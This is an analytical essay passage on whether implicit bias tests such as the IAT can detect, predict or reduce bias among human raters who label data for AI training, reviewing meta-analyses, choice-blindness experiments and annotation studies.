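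A harder objection is that people may be basing their predictions on their conscious opinions. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* tested this in eight experiments with 6,794 participants. The experiments shifted people's implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that anyone relying on conscious opinion would predict the wrong result. On average, participants did predict the wrong result. The association between predictions and implicit scores was .38 among people whose two attitudes agreed and .11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris reported similar results from four such experiments, which may overlap with these eight, and concluded that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious.

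The results for baked goods are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Participants had also rated how much they liked each item, and these ratings had a relationship of .30 with their IAT scores. This fell to .01 once Goedderz and Hahn took the predictions into account, while the predictions remained about as accurate as before (.40). If people had simply copied their stated opinions, their predictions should have added little information beyond the ratings. The results may differ because people have a feeling to consult when they think of cake or a familiar social group, but not when an experimenter has just created the attitude. People may also consult the feeling less in some settings. Goedderz and colleagues found that online participants' predictions stayed closer to their stated opinions, which partly explained their lower accuracy.

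Philosophers also disagree about whether people sense these attitudes directly or infer them from their own past behavior. A vendor doesn't need to settle this, because an accurate answer is useful however the rater arrived at it. The vendor should worry more about a rater who sincerely believes she has nothing against a dialect but still reacts badly to it. The experiments with conflicting attitudes suggest that she is the most likely to misjudge her own reactions.

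### One attitude or two

If people know most of what the IAT picks up, it may be measuring the same attitudes as a questionnaire. The two correlate weakly, which researchers long took as a sign that implicit attitudes are separate and hidden. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick point out that noise in the tests and people's reluctance to admit to prejudice would also produce weak correlations. In several studies the correlation was quite large among people who made little effort to control prejudiced reactions and close to zero among those who tried hard, as one would expect if people were holding back something they knew.

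Schimmack argues that nobody has shown that the IAT measures something separate from the attitudes people report. If it did, two implicit measures of racial attitudes should agree with each other better than either agrees with a questionnaire. In a large dataset he examined, the race IAT correlated at .24 with evaluative priming, another implicit measure, and at .31 with people's ratings of their own attitudes. For political attitudes, the correlations were .38 and .63.

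A single attitude could produce the racial figures. Evaluative priming and self-ratings correlated at .15, and one underlying attitude would produce all three correlations if it correlated at .70 with the IAT, .44 with self-ratings and .34 with priming. For example, the correlation between the IAT and self-ratings would be .70 × .44 = .31. Three correlations are too few to test whether there is only one attitude, but these data give no reason to add a second.

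Implicit measures may disagree partly because the tasks are so different. Laukenmann and Calanchini, in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*, tried to rule out that explanation. They gave 372 people three tests of the stereotype that Black men are threatening: an IAT, a task in which participants tell guns from tools after glimpsing a face, and a simulation in which they decide whether to shoot. They matched the tests on features such as the pictures and time limits, and used a statistical model to separate racial bias from the ability to respond correctly. The ability estimates correlated highly across all three tests. The bias estimates correlated only moderately between the gun and shooting tasks, and neither correlated with the bias estimate from the IAT. Two vendors that screened raters with different tests could therefore reject quite different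 people.

Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva defend implicit measures in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*, but they agree that people can be conscious of the attitudes and that there is no evidence for two separate stores of them. In their view, the tests differ from questionnaires in the conditions under which people respond. Someone taking an IAT reacts quickly and without meaning to express an opinion, whereas a questionnaire gives her time to decide what she thinks. Her quick reactions also depend on what the situation brings to mind, so she may respond differently on two tasks.

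Schimmack replies that a test of the same attitudes has to offer something a cheaper questionnaire does not. The IAT does pick up something that direct ratings do not. When more than 3,000 medical students took the race IAT three times over six years, their IAT scores correlated with each other at .37 to .40, but with a direct rating of their feelings at only .17 to .20. Schimmack attributes the difference to the test method, and people do vary in how well they handle the sorting task. But lasting differences in people's quick reactions would produce the same pattern, so repeated IATs alone cannot show which explanation is right.

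### What a questionnaire can find out

Corneille and Gawronski conclude in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that asking people directly is usually better. For raters, how well this works depends largely on what the vendor wants to learn. The score-prediction studies show that people can say which groups they react to more or less favorably. They are much worse at saying how biased they are compared with other people, which is what a vendor would need to know to choose among applicants.

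When Goedderz and Hahn compared people with one another on the same test, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged only .21 for social groups, against .39 for baked goods. The IATs were about equally consistent for both, so noise does not explain the gap. Participants used the full scale when predicting their reactions to baked goods, but rarely went beyond "slightly more positive" for social groups. A vendor cannot use self-reports to identify strongly biased annotators if everyone with a bias calls it slight.

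The wording of questions can help people acknowledge their biases. In six studies reported in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski asked participants to predict their IAT responses to pictures of minority groups. Participants who made these predictions then reported more bias on ordinary questionnaires or were more willing to acknowledge being racially biased. A vendor could similarly show raters two openings in different dialects and ask which one they warm to first, then ask what they think of the dialects. The answers would be more believable if they were anonymous and didn't affect anyone's job. The vendor then couldn't use them to screen individual raters, but it could still learn about its raters as a group.

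### Reasons for a choice

Even a rater who answers such questions honestly may not know what influenced a particular choice. Inzlicht, a psychologist and critic of the IAT, reports in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* that Gawronski still thinks people probably behave in biased ways without realizing it. Gawronski criticizes researchers for giving people IATs instead of studying this directly.

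The classic demonstration that people can be unaware of their biases involves the position of objects, not social groups. Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and they instead described differences in the stockings.

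In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers asked people to defend choices they had not made. Johansson and colleagues (2005) had participants choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. When experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

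Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people doing the work of AI raters. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from a set of preference labels that Anthropic had made public. After half of the choices, the rater saw a new page with only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and was asked to write a reason for the choice. Four of these pages showed the answer that the rater had rejected.

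Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. One rater, judging answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and he praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The reasons raters wrote after unnoticed swaps were as long as those they wrote for their actual choices, and took about as much time to write.

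Raters probably noticed some of the 91 percent of swaps that went unchallenged. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater wrote, when explaining the choice, that the answer was not the one they had picked. Nine raters who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have thought the swaps were a technical fault, or not wanted to make trouble. Some of the other written explanations matched the answer the rater had originally chosen, which suggests that the rater remembered part of it. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, since the raters in this study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

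Wu treats the result as evidence that preference labels are unreliable, but it is stronger evidence that raters' explanations are. The raters had already chosen before the swap, and a real system would have recorded their original choice. A rater can write a fluent and specific justification for an answer he rejected a moment earlier, so such a justification is poor evidence of what decided his choice. If a thousand raters explain their choices and none mentions dialect, dialect may still have influenced them.

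Written reasons can still be useful, though a developer shouldn't use them to rule out a bias. The participants who said that a machine speaking African American English sounded like mockery raised an objection that counting choices would not have revealed.

Before testing whether raters are unaware of an influence, a developer has to show that the influence exists, for example with matched pairs that differ only in dialect. Asking the raters is not enough, as Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick explain, because someone who denies being influenced may be protecting her reputation. They suggest looking at people who are both motivated and able to correct for the influence. Suppose raters earn a bonus for ignoring dialect and have plenty of time, but still choose the standard-English answer in 53 percent of pairs. If they could have corrected for the effect of dialect had they noticed it, they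 most likely did not notice it.

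## Whether test scores predict behavior and raters' labels

A vendor has a reason to test its raters for bias only if the scores predict the raters' labels. The skeptic's third premise is that they don't, because the scores barely predict how people behave outside the test.

Psychologists call the link between a score and such behavior the test's predictive validity, and usually express it as a correlation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in behavior that the score explains, so a correlation of .15 explains about 2 percent. Incremental validity is how much the score improves the prediction when the researcher already has another measure, usually a questionnaire. A test can have predictive validity but no incremental validity if the questionnaire already provides all the information about behavior that the score does.

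Suppose that 1,000 raters compare pairs of equally good answers and choose the one in standard English 53 percent of the time on average. Individual raters' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and correlate at .15 with their scores on a race IAT. If the vendor dismisses the 100 raters with the highest scores, the average for the other 900 falls to about 52.85 percent, or to about 52.7 percent if the correlation is .30. Even a test that perfectly identified the 100 raters who choose standard English most often would lower the average only to about 52 percent, because the raters share most of the bias in this example.

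### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between a test and a behavior. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behavior measure)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they could measure both variables without error. If it is .30 and each measure has a reliability of .5, the observed correlation is .30 × √(.5 × .5) = .15. The share of variance explained falls from 9 percent to about 2 percent.

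A reliability of .5 is realistic for a single IAT, and experiments often measure behavior with only a few decisions, which are also noisy. A correlation of .15 is therefore compatible with a moderate relationship between people's associations and their behavior. Researchers can correct for the noise by dividing .15 by .5, which gives an estimate of .30, but this also doubles the margin of error. A plausible range of .05 to .25 for the observed correlation becomes .10 to .50 after correction.

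The corrected figure is also more useful to a theorist than to a vendor, which has to work with the scores people actually get. The vendor could give each rater eight IATs, which would raise the reliability of the average score to about .89. It could also measure the labels better by collecting more of them. If raters' true rates of choosing standard English have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured rate has a reliability of about .5 with 100 matched pairs per rater and about .9 with 900. Using eight IATs and 900 pairs per rater would raise the observed correlation from .15 to about .27. But the vendor would then already know from the 900 choices how often each rater chooses standard English, and would no longer need an IAT to predict it.

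### Estimates from the meta-analyses

The first large meta-analysis, by Greenwald and colleagues in 2009, was encouraging. It combined 122 research reports covering 184 independent samples and 14,900 people. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with measures of behavior, judgment and physiological reactions. Explicit measures, available for 156 of the samples, had a higher average correlation (.361), but their correlations varied much more. They were lower on socially sensitive topics, where people may adjust their answers to make a good impression. In the 32 samples about behavior between Black and White people, the average correlation was about .24 for the IAT and .12 for explicit measures.

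Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) reached a much less favorable conclusion. They examined only racial and ethnic bias and found an average correlation of about .15 between IAT scores and outcomes. The IAT poorly predicted every type of outcome except brain activity, and it did no better than simple questionnaires.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019) had more data on behavior toward social groups than either earlier team, with 217 research reports and 36,071 people. The IAT's average correlation with behavior was only about .10. When they used implicit and explicit measures together to predict behavior, each made a small separate contribution, with standardized coefficients of .14 and .11 respectively.

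Part of the disagreement comes from differences in subject matter. The .274 figure covers topics such as politics and consumer choice, where people usually know what they prefer and are willing to say so. Greenwald and colleagues found that both kinds of measure predicted behavior better when they agreed more closely. For race alone, the estimates are closer, at .24 and .15.

The teams also disagreed about which results to include. Greenwald and colleagues counted results that theory gave them a reason to expect, while Oswald and colleagues also counted results that nobody had predicted. Including everything can make a real relationship look weaker, because some of the outcomes have little to do with the attitude. But a researcher who decides afterwards which outcomes are relevant may unintentionally leave out the ones the test failed to predict.

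Kurdi and colleagues found that results depended heavily on study design. The IAT predicted behavior better when the study was designed to test such prediction, when it used the standard version of the test, and when the behavior involved directly comparing two groups. The average correlation was .37 in the 13 samples with the most favorable combination of features and .02 in the six with the least favorable. The higher figure may be more relevant to preference labels, since a rater who compares a standard-English answer with one in African American English is making a direct comparison. However, it comes from only 13 samples, and Kurdi and colleagues warned that most studies in this field were much too small. A researcher needs about 780 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .10.

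Some of the best-known early findings also look weaker on a second analysis. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* reanalyzed two studies of implicit bias and discrimination, from 2001 and 2005. Adding race IAT scores barely reduced the errors in predicting behavior, and the results changed when the analysts allowed for outliers or for unreliable ratings of the participants' behavior.

Some tests predict somewhat better than others. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four implicit measures using data from more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was the single-category IAT, a variant in which people sort members of only one group. It also added the most predictive power when combined with other measures.

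Individual studies still produce null results. PsyPost's *common test of implicit racial bias fails to predict prosocial behavior* describes an experiment in which 456 people could share money with someone else. Lee, an economist at Rice University, found no evidence that IAT scores were related to racial bias in how much participants gave. An experiment of this size can easily miss a correlation below .10, so the result is consistent with the average correlation in the largest meta-analysis.

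### A joint test by supporters and critics

Researchers who disagreed later ran a study together, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026). They describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test that both sides regard as fair. The 13 authors included at least one contributor to each of the three meta-analyses.

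In one study, 2,114 White Americans completed four implicit measures, four self-report measures of racial attitudes and four laboratory tasks designed to detect discrimination. The implicit measures were the standard race IAT, a single-category IAT with only Black faces, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. In one of the laboratory tasks, participants decided whether to trust a partner with money.

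Axt and colleagues analyzed the results with structural equation modeling, which treats each task as a noisy measure of something researchers can't observe directly. If people who discriminate on one of the four behavioral tasks also tend to do so on the others, the model attributes the overlap to a general tendency to discriminate and the rest to noise or to features of each task. The team modeled implicit and explicit attitudes the same way, then estimated how well each predicted the general tendency. They repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices of method to check that the conclusions didn't depend on any one of them.

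Implicit measures correlated modestly with discrimination and explained about 2.5 percent of the variance beyond what self-reports explained. Self-reports predicted it much better, explaining about 45 percent. Both percentages refer to the underlying tendency to discriminate, with the noise removed. Because the behavioral tasks had weak reliability, a person's raw scores would predict their behavior on any one task much less accurately. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, reports raw correlations of .03, .14, .05 and .11 between the standard IAT and the four tasks, so the IAT explained at most 2 percent of the variance in any of them.

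These results count against using the IAT as a screening tool, especially since self-reports did much better on race, where the IAT had done better in the 2009 meta-analysis. But the participants had no job at stake when they answered the questionnaires, so a vendor could not count on the 45 percent when screening applicants.

There was also some evidence that implicit measures predict behavior better for people who have low executive function (roughly, control over attention and impulses) or little motivation to control prejudice. This fits the theory that quick reactions affect behavior mainly when a person can't or doesn't want to override them. But Kurdi and colleagues had found that the IAT predicted controllable actions about as well as uncontrollable ones, so it is unclear whether giving raters more time to think would weaken the link between their scores and their labels.

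The collaborators disagreed about how much the 2.5 percent matters, and write that their results allow both optimistic and pessimistic readings. They agreed that the next step is to find out whether the results also hold in organizations where people are accountable for their decisions. Professional rating may be such a setting, if the vendor checks its raters' work.

### What the reanalyses assume

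Critics soon questioned even the 2.5 percent. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures*, Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people who each had a single racial attitude that influenced their behavior. A questionnaire and an implicit test both measured this attitude with some noise, and the implicit test measured nothing else relevant. Yet when Feraco used both to predict behavior, each had a statistically significant coefficient, .19 for the questionnaire and .10 for the implicit test, because two rough measurements of the same thing are more accurate than one. Incremental validity in a regression is therefore not enough to show that a person has two attitudes.

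Axt and colleagues had already allowed for noise in the individual tasks, but Feraco objects that the same problem can return at the level of the underlying attitudes. Axt and colleagues' model treats implicit and explicit attitudes as separate causes of discrimination and leaves out any general racial attitude that might lie behind both. When Feraco added a general attitude to the model, the separate contribution of implicit attitudes fell to about .09 and was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient was about .60 for explicit attitudes and about .15 for the general attitude.

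These coefficients deserve little weight. Feraco's model, as printed, has eight unknowns describing how the attitudes and the tendency to discriminate are related, but the data provide only six numbers to estimate them from: the variances of implicit attitudes, explicit attitudes and discrimination, and the three covariances between them. Many sets of coefficients therefore fit equally well. For example, if the general attitude has no direct effect on discrimination, the model reproduces the original estimates. The simulation is still a good reason for caution, but the reanalysis doesn't establish that the implicit contribution disappears.

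Schimmack criticizes the tests themselves. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* points out that the underlying "implicit attitude" in the published model correlates at only .08 with evaluative priming and .25 with affect misattribution, so it is measured mostly by the two IATs. These are nearly the same task, and people who are good at one for reasons unrelated to race will probably be good at the other. But the model assumes that the two tests have only the attitude in common.

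That assumption is questionable. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, which suggests that IAT scores depend more on people's conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on their automatic associations. If so, a person could get similar scores on both IATs because she is cautious.

When Schimmack allowed the two IATs to share such an influence, a model with just one racial attitude behind all 12 measures fitted the data very well. But this model treats the behavioral tasks as further signs of the attitude, so it cannot separate what people feel from what they do. He also added three correlations between pairs of measures after seeing where a simpler model failed. All three are plausible, but choosing them this way makes the good fit less impressive.

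In another version, Schimmack assumed that the standard IAT and the affect misattribution procedure measure the implicit attitude equally well. The estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rose from .41 in the published model to .74 (95% confidence interval .56 to .92). The interval excludes 1, so even this version leaves some room for a separate implicit attitude. The study had too few implicit measures that worked well to determine which assumption is right. If a vendor already has honest answers to a good questionnaire, it can reasonably expect implicit tests to add between nothing and a few percent.

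### Small effects over many decisions

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in 2015 that even correlations of this size can matter to society if they affect many people, or the same people repeatedly. In *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, Fuller similarly reads the meta-analyses as evidence that implicit bias is linked to biased behavior with important effects on individuals and groups, though he adds that this does not prove that implicit bias causes the behavior.

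The argument is easy to apply to preference labels, since a bias of 3 percentage points hardly matters in one comparison but affects the reward model when it is repeated across a million.

The difficulty is that a correlation between test scores and behavior says nothing about how biased people are on average. It shows only that people with higher scores tend to behave differently from people with lower ones. Here are two invented pools of raters, with the percentage of equal pairs in which they choose standard English:

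| Raters' IAT scores | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 54% | 50% |
| Average | 53% | 49% |
| One standard deviation below average | 52% | 48% |

If individual rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is .20 in both pools. In pool A, the labels favor standard English, and the effect accumulates as predicted. In pool B, the raters with high scores are neutral and the others favor the dialect, so over a million comparisons the dialect would be chosen more often than standard English.

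A pattern like pool B's has appeared in real data. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* reanalyzed a study by McConnell and Leibold that had become a standard example of IAT scores predicting discrimination against Black people. The reanalysis found that participants' behavior was instead consistent with a bias in favor of Black people. Higher scores may have gone with a weaker preference for Black people rather than with discrimination against them.

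Labels can also be biased when IAT scores don't predict them. If every rater in a pool chose standard English 53 percent of the time, the labels would be biased toward standard English, but IAT scores could not predict the raters' rates because those rates would not vary. Weak predictive validity is therefore no evidence that labels are fair. The argument about small effects also gives a developer no reason to use an IAT, because the average lean in the labels is what accumulates, and the developer can measure it without anyone's score.

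### Raters who label hate speech

Most research on whether test scores predict behavior uses laboratory tasks. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, took the more direct approach of giving IATs to people who were labeling data. The labels were for training hate speech detectors, so these people judged single posts instead of comparing two answers.

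The researchers recruited 1,228 American adults and showed them 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The researchers chose posts on which trained raters had disagreed. Participants read a short definition of hate speech and decided whether each post met it. They also rated a typical member of each group on friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. For the main analysis, the researchers dropped 371 people who failed checks on whether they understood the definition, leaving 857.

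Participants labeled more posts about a group as hate speech when they rated that group as more competent on the questionnaire. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with about 3 percent more hate labels. Ratings of the group's warmth made no significant difference. Davani and colleagues suggest that people ignore attacks on groups they think little of, and so leave hateful posts about those groups unlabeled.

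The IAT results were in the opposite direction. Each participant took an IAT about one of the eight groups, and about 150 people took each test. Participants with more measured bias against a group applied more hate labels to posts about it (coefficient 0.09, standard error 0.027). A vendor that rejected applicants with high scores because it expected biased raters to overlook hate speech would have lost some of the raters who flagged the most posts.

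The preprint's text reports this effect as 0.1 percent more hate labels per point on the IAT, which appears to be a mistake. In the preprint's Poisson regression, a coefficient b means that each additional point multiplies the expected number of labels by e^b. The IAT coefficient is 0.09, and e^0.09 is 1.094, so each point corresponds to about 9 percent more hate labels, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 15 percent. The preprint converts its questionnaire coefficient of 0.03 into 3 percent in the same way.

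One point is a large difference on the IAT. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, someone one standard deviation above average would apply about 4 percent more hate labels than someone with an average score. If raters would otherwise each flag three of the seven posts about a group, that is about one extra label for every nine raters.

This result has several limitations. Eight tests with 150 people each would require about 1,200 participants, so the analysis probably included many of those who had failed the checks. Each person took only one test, which makes it hard to separate differences between raters from differences between the eight sets of posts, although the statistical model partly adjusted for this. It is also unclear why people with stronger negative associations would flag more posts. They may be more familiar with the stereotypes and insults in the posts, but Davani and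 colleagues did not test this.

Davani, Atari and colleagues did not include the IAT analysis in the published version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023). They relied on the questionnaire and cautioned that their results "do not directly explain the effects of implicit biases" on labeling. The coefficient of 0.09 is therefore an early finding from the supplement to a preprint.

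In a second study in the published version, Davani and colleagues examined 27,665 posts labeled by 18 trained research assistants. They estimated how competent each group is stereotypically considered from how closely its name is related to words about competence in a large body of English text. By majority vote, the assistants labeled posts about stereotypically incompetent groups hateful more often, whereas the untrained participants had flagged fewer posts about groups they considered incompetent. Davani and colleagues think this may be because the assistants' training emphasized harm to marginalized groups, because most of them were young, educated and liberal, or because more of the posts about these groups really were hateful. If training or background can reverse the relationship, a vendor cannot assume that an attitude score predicts the same labels in two pools of raters.

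In a third study, they trained three kinds of hate-speech detector on the assistants' labels. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups that people stereotype as cold or incompetent. Two of the detectors were built on language models that might have picked up the stereotypes from other text. The third relied on word frequencies and showed the same pattern, so language models can't fully explain it. Still, any detector could learn to associate a group's name with hate speech if the name often appears in hateful posts, even if the raters labeled every post correctly.

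Davani and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that is closer to the dialect example. In it, Sap and colleagues found that raters' racist beliefs were related to how toxic they judged both anti-Black messages and text in African American English to be. The study supports asking raters about their views, but it provides little evidence about whether an IAT would add anything.

### Raters who label faces

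In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) also looked for a link between stereotypes and labels, but without an implicit test. They recruited 98 raters, split equally across seven ethnic groups and between men and women. Each rater saw 14 face photographs, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex. For each photograph, they estimated the person's income on a scale from low to high and rated how warm, competent, competitive and high in status the person seemed.

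Estimated income correlated at .77 with perceived status, .54 with competence and .43 with competition, but had almost no relationship with warmth (.05). The first three correlations are far higher than any average for the IAT, mostly because of how the questions were designed. The same rater judged the same face on both status and income in one sitting, and the two judgments are nearly the same. A correlation between them shows that raters are consistent, but it doesn't show that a stereotype they already held changed the label.

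Income estimates also depended on the combination of the rater's ethnicity and the ethnicity of the person in the photograph. Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, repeated the study with 98 raters and new photographs of people who had stated their own ethnicity and sex. The correlation with status was almost the same (.78), but the combination of ethnicities no longer had a significant effect on estimated income (p = .21). The effect would have been useful to a vendor if it had held up, because it suggested that different groups of raters have different biases, some of which might cancel in a mixed pool.

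In the repeat, raters from some ethnic groups gave higher income estimates overall than others. Pairwise preference labels would largely avoid such differences. In both studies, the ethnicity of the person photographed had a much clearer effect on estimated income than the rater's ethnicity. Raters from different backgrounds seem to have shared many assumptions, so recruiting a more diverse pool would not have removed them. However, with only eight photographs per ethnic group, some of the effect could come from the particular people shown.

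In another experiment from the 2024 paper, Haliburton and colleagues asked 210 raters to draw boxes around objects in ten street scenes from a dataset for self-driving cars. Accuracy varied with the rater's ethnicity, though stereotypes about people should have little to do with drawing boxes. Differences in experience, equipment or understanding of the instructions might explain the result. Those differences could also affect labels in tasks that involve social groups, where they are easy to mistake for the effects of stereotypes.

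None of these experiments gave an IAT to people who were comparing a language model's answers. Researchers could have raters take several IATs and then label matched pairs that differ only in dialect. They would need about 350 raters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .15, and more than twice as many for .10. They should also include a questionnaire, to see whether adding the IAT improves predictions of the labels. The labels would directly show how much each rater favors one dialect, so the IAT scores would mainly help researchers investigate why. A strong correlation would suggest that the raters' associations play a part, and would give a vendor some reason to try changing them.

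## Whether a rater's bias can be reduced

A developer that cannot identify its most biased raters might try to make all its raters less biased. The skeptic's fourth premise is that this fails too, because interventions against implicit bias do not last and do not change behavior. An intervention can lower people's scores on implicit bias tests for a few minutes, keep them low for weeks, or change what people do, and achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The behavior that matters to a developer is which of two answers a rater chooses.

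### Lower scores for an afternoon

In 2014, Lai and colleagues compared 17 brief interventions designed to weaken the preference for White people that most participants show on the race IAT. They also tested a sham intervention that taught people to fake the test. Eight of the 17 lowered scores immediately, and so did the sham. The successful interventions tended to be vivid and personal, or gave people a concrete strategy. Asking participants to reflect on equality or to take a Black person's perspective mostly had no effect.

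Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested the nine successful interventions again, this time on 6,321 students, and invited the students back later to see whether the effects had lasted. The most effective one, apart from the sham, was a story. It worked as follows:

1. The participant reads a story about herself, in which she is walking down a street late at night after drinking at a bar.
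2. A White man in his forties attacks her, throws her into the trunk of his car and drives away. Later he opens the trunk and attacks her again.
3. A young Black man sees the second attack, knocks the attacker out and saves her.
4. The researchers tell her that the next task is supposed to affirm the associations "White = Bad" and "Black = Good", and ask her to keep the story in mind during it.
5. She takes the IAT, and takes it again online a day or more later.

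The fourth step complicates the result because participants learn from it which way the researchers hope they will score. The same was true of several other interventions. In one, participants made an "if-then plan" to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face.

The larger of the two experiments involved more than 5,000 students at 17 American universities, who returned after 1.9 days on average. These were the average D scores for some of the groups:

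| Group | Before | Immediately after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Story | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| If-then plan | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Instructions for faking | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

Scores fell even in the group that received no intervention, as they tend to when people repeat an IAT. Compared with that group, the story lowered scores by 0.21 at first and by 0.05 at follow-up, and the second difference was too small to distinguish from zero. When Lai and colleagues pooled both experiments, all nine interventions had an immediate effect and none had a reliable effect later. The if-then plan came closest, with a delayed effect of 0.12 standard deviations, but Lai and colleagues thought this was probably a false positive, given how many tests they had run. The larger experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a delayed effect of 0.22 standard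 deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

The sham told people to slow down when "Black" shared a key with "bad" and to speed up when "White" did. It lowered IAT scores by 1.03 standard deviations, about twice as much as the story (0.52). Among the online volunteers in the 2014 competition, its effect was only 0.39. Lai and colleagues suggest that students earning course credit may have been more willing to follow the instructions. Paid raters have at least as much reason to comply. If a vendor trained its raters and their IAT scores fell, the vendor could not tell whether they had become less biased or had worked out what it wanted.

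The effects faded quickly. Students who came back sooner showed no more benefit than those who came back later, which suggests that most of the fading happened within about a day. An email mistake in the smaller experiment led 91 students to take the second session less than an hour after the first. That delay is closer to the length of a rating session, but 91 students is only about nine per group, too few to show whether an effect lasts an hour.

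### From scores to behavior

Lai and colleagues did not measure how participants treated anyone. The best source of evidence on behavior is *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019), which combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies covered racial bias, drinking, self-esteem and many other topics, and they compared many procedures. The researchers therefore used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures even if no study has tested them against each other. If one study compares A with B and another compares A with C, the two results together give an estimate of how B and C differ.

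The most effective procedures for reducing bias gave people a goal, such as appearing unprejudiced, and lowered implicit scores by 0.29 standard deviations. Procedures that tried to weaken an association, for example by showing pictures of admired Black people, lowered scores by 0.23. These modest figures may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that some small studies with disappointing findings were missing. Nearly all of the procedures took a single session, and only 38 of the samples included a test after a delay, so the meta-analysis is mainly evidence about brief interventions.

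Effects on behavior were smaller still. Procedures that directly weakened an association reduced biased behavior by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.20, and the other methods had no reliable effect. Suppose again that raters choose standard English in 53 percent of equal pairs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between raters. A reduction of 0.10 standard deviations would lower the average to 52.5 percent, removing a sixth of the bias, and a reduction of 0.20, the top of the interval, would remove a third.

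Forscher, Lai and colleagues also tested whether the changes in scores caused the changes in behavior. If a training makes people behave more fairly by lowering their scores, trained people should have lower scores than untrained people, and among people who had the same training, those with lower scores should behave more fairly. The researchers estimated both relationships and multiplied them to get the indirect effect, which is the part of the training's effect on behavior that passes through the score. In the 63 samples with enough data, they could not distinguish the indirect effect from zero.

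Any effect on behavior through the score would have been small anyway. A typical successful procedure lowered scores by about 0.25 standard deviations, and scores correlated with behavior at only .09 in these studies. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, the procedure would change behavior by only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.25 × 0.09). If both measures had a reliability of .5, correcting for noise would raise this to about 0.06, or about 0.3 percentage points in the example. A developer therefore has little to gain from lowering these scores, even if the true effect is not zero.

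The mediation test cannot show that associations don't influence behavior. Some procedures, like the sham, probably changed how people approached the implicit bias test without changing any association, so there would be no reason to expect their behavior to change. The analysis also assumes that nothing else distorts the relationship between scores and behavior. For instance, a training might weaken an association but also make people anxious around the group, and the anxiety could hide the benefit. However, Forscher, Lai and colleagues point out that most distortions of the relationship would make mediation look stronger than it is.

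They also consider a more radical explanation, that the associations are like a scar. Living in a society that often pairs "Black" with "bad" would leave a trace that tests can detect but that doesn't cause anything. They admit that this explanation is incomplete, because in experiments on newly formed attitudes, changes in implicit attitudes do seem to lead to changes in reported attitudes. But if the scar theory is right about long-standing racial associations, lowering a rater's score would be pointless even if the change were permanent.

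Behavior can also change without a change in implicit bias scores. Six procedures that threatened people's sense of identity increased biased behavior by 0.39 standard deviations but hardly affected implicit scores. An intervention might also improve behavior without affecting the IAT, so unchanged scores alone are not a good reason for a developer to reject a training program.

### Breaking a habit

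The best-known attempt at lasting change treats bias as a bad habit that people can break if they are motivated, know when it occurs and practice alternatives. *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* (Devine, Forscher and colleagues, 2012) reported dramatic reductions in IAT scores among people who received training based on this idea and none in a control group. The experiment had 91 students, and the reduction was still present eight weeks after the training, according to *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, a review that defends the approach.

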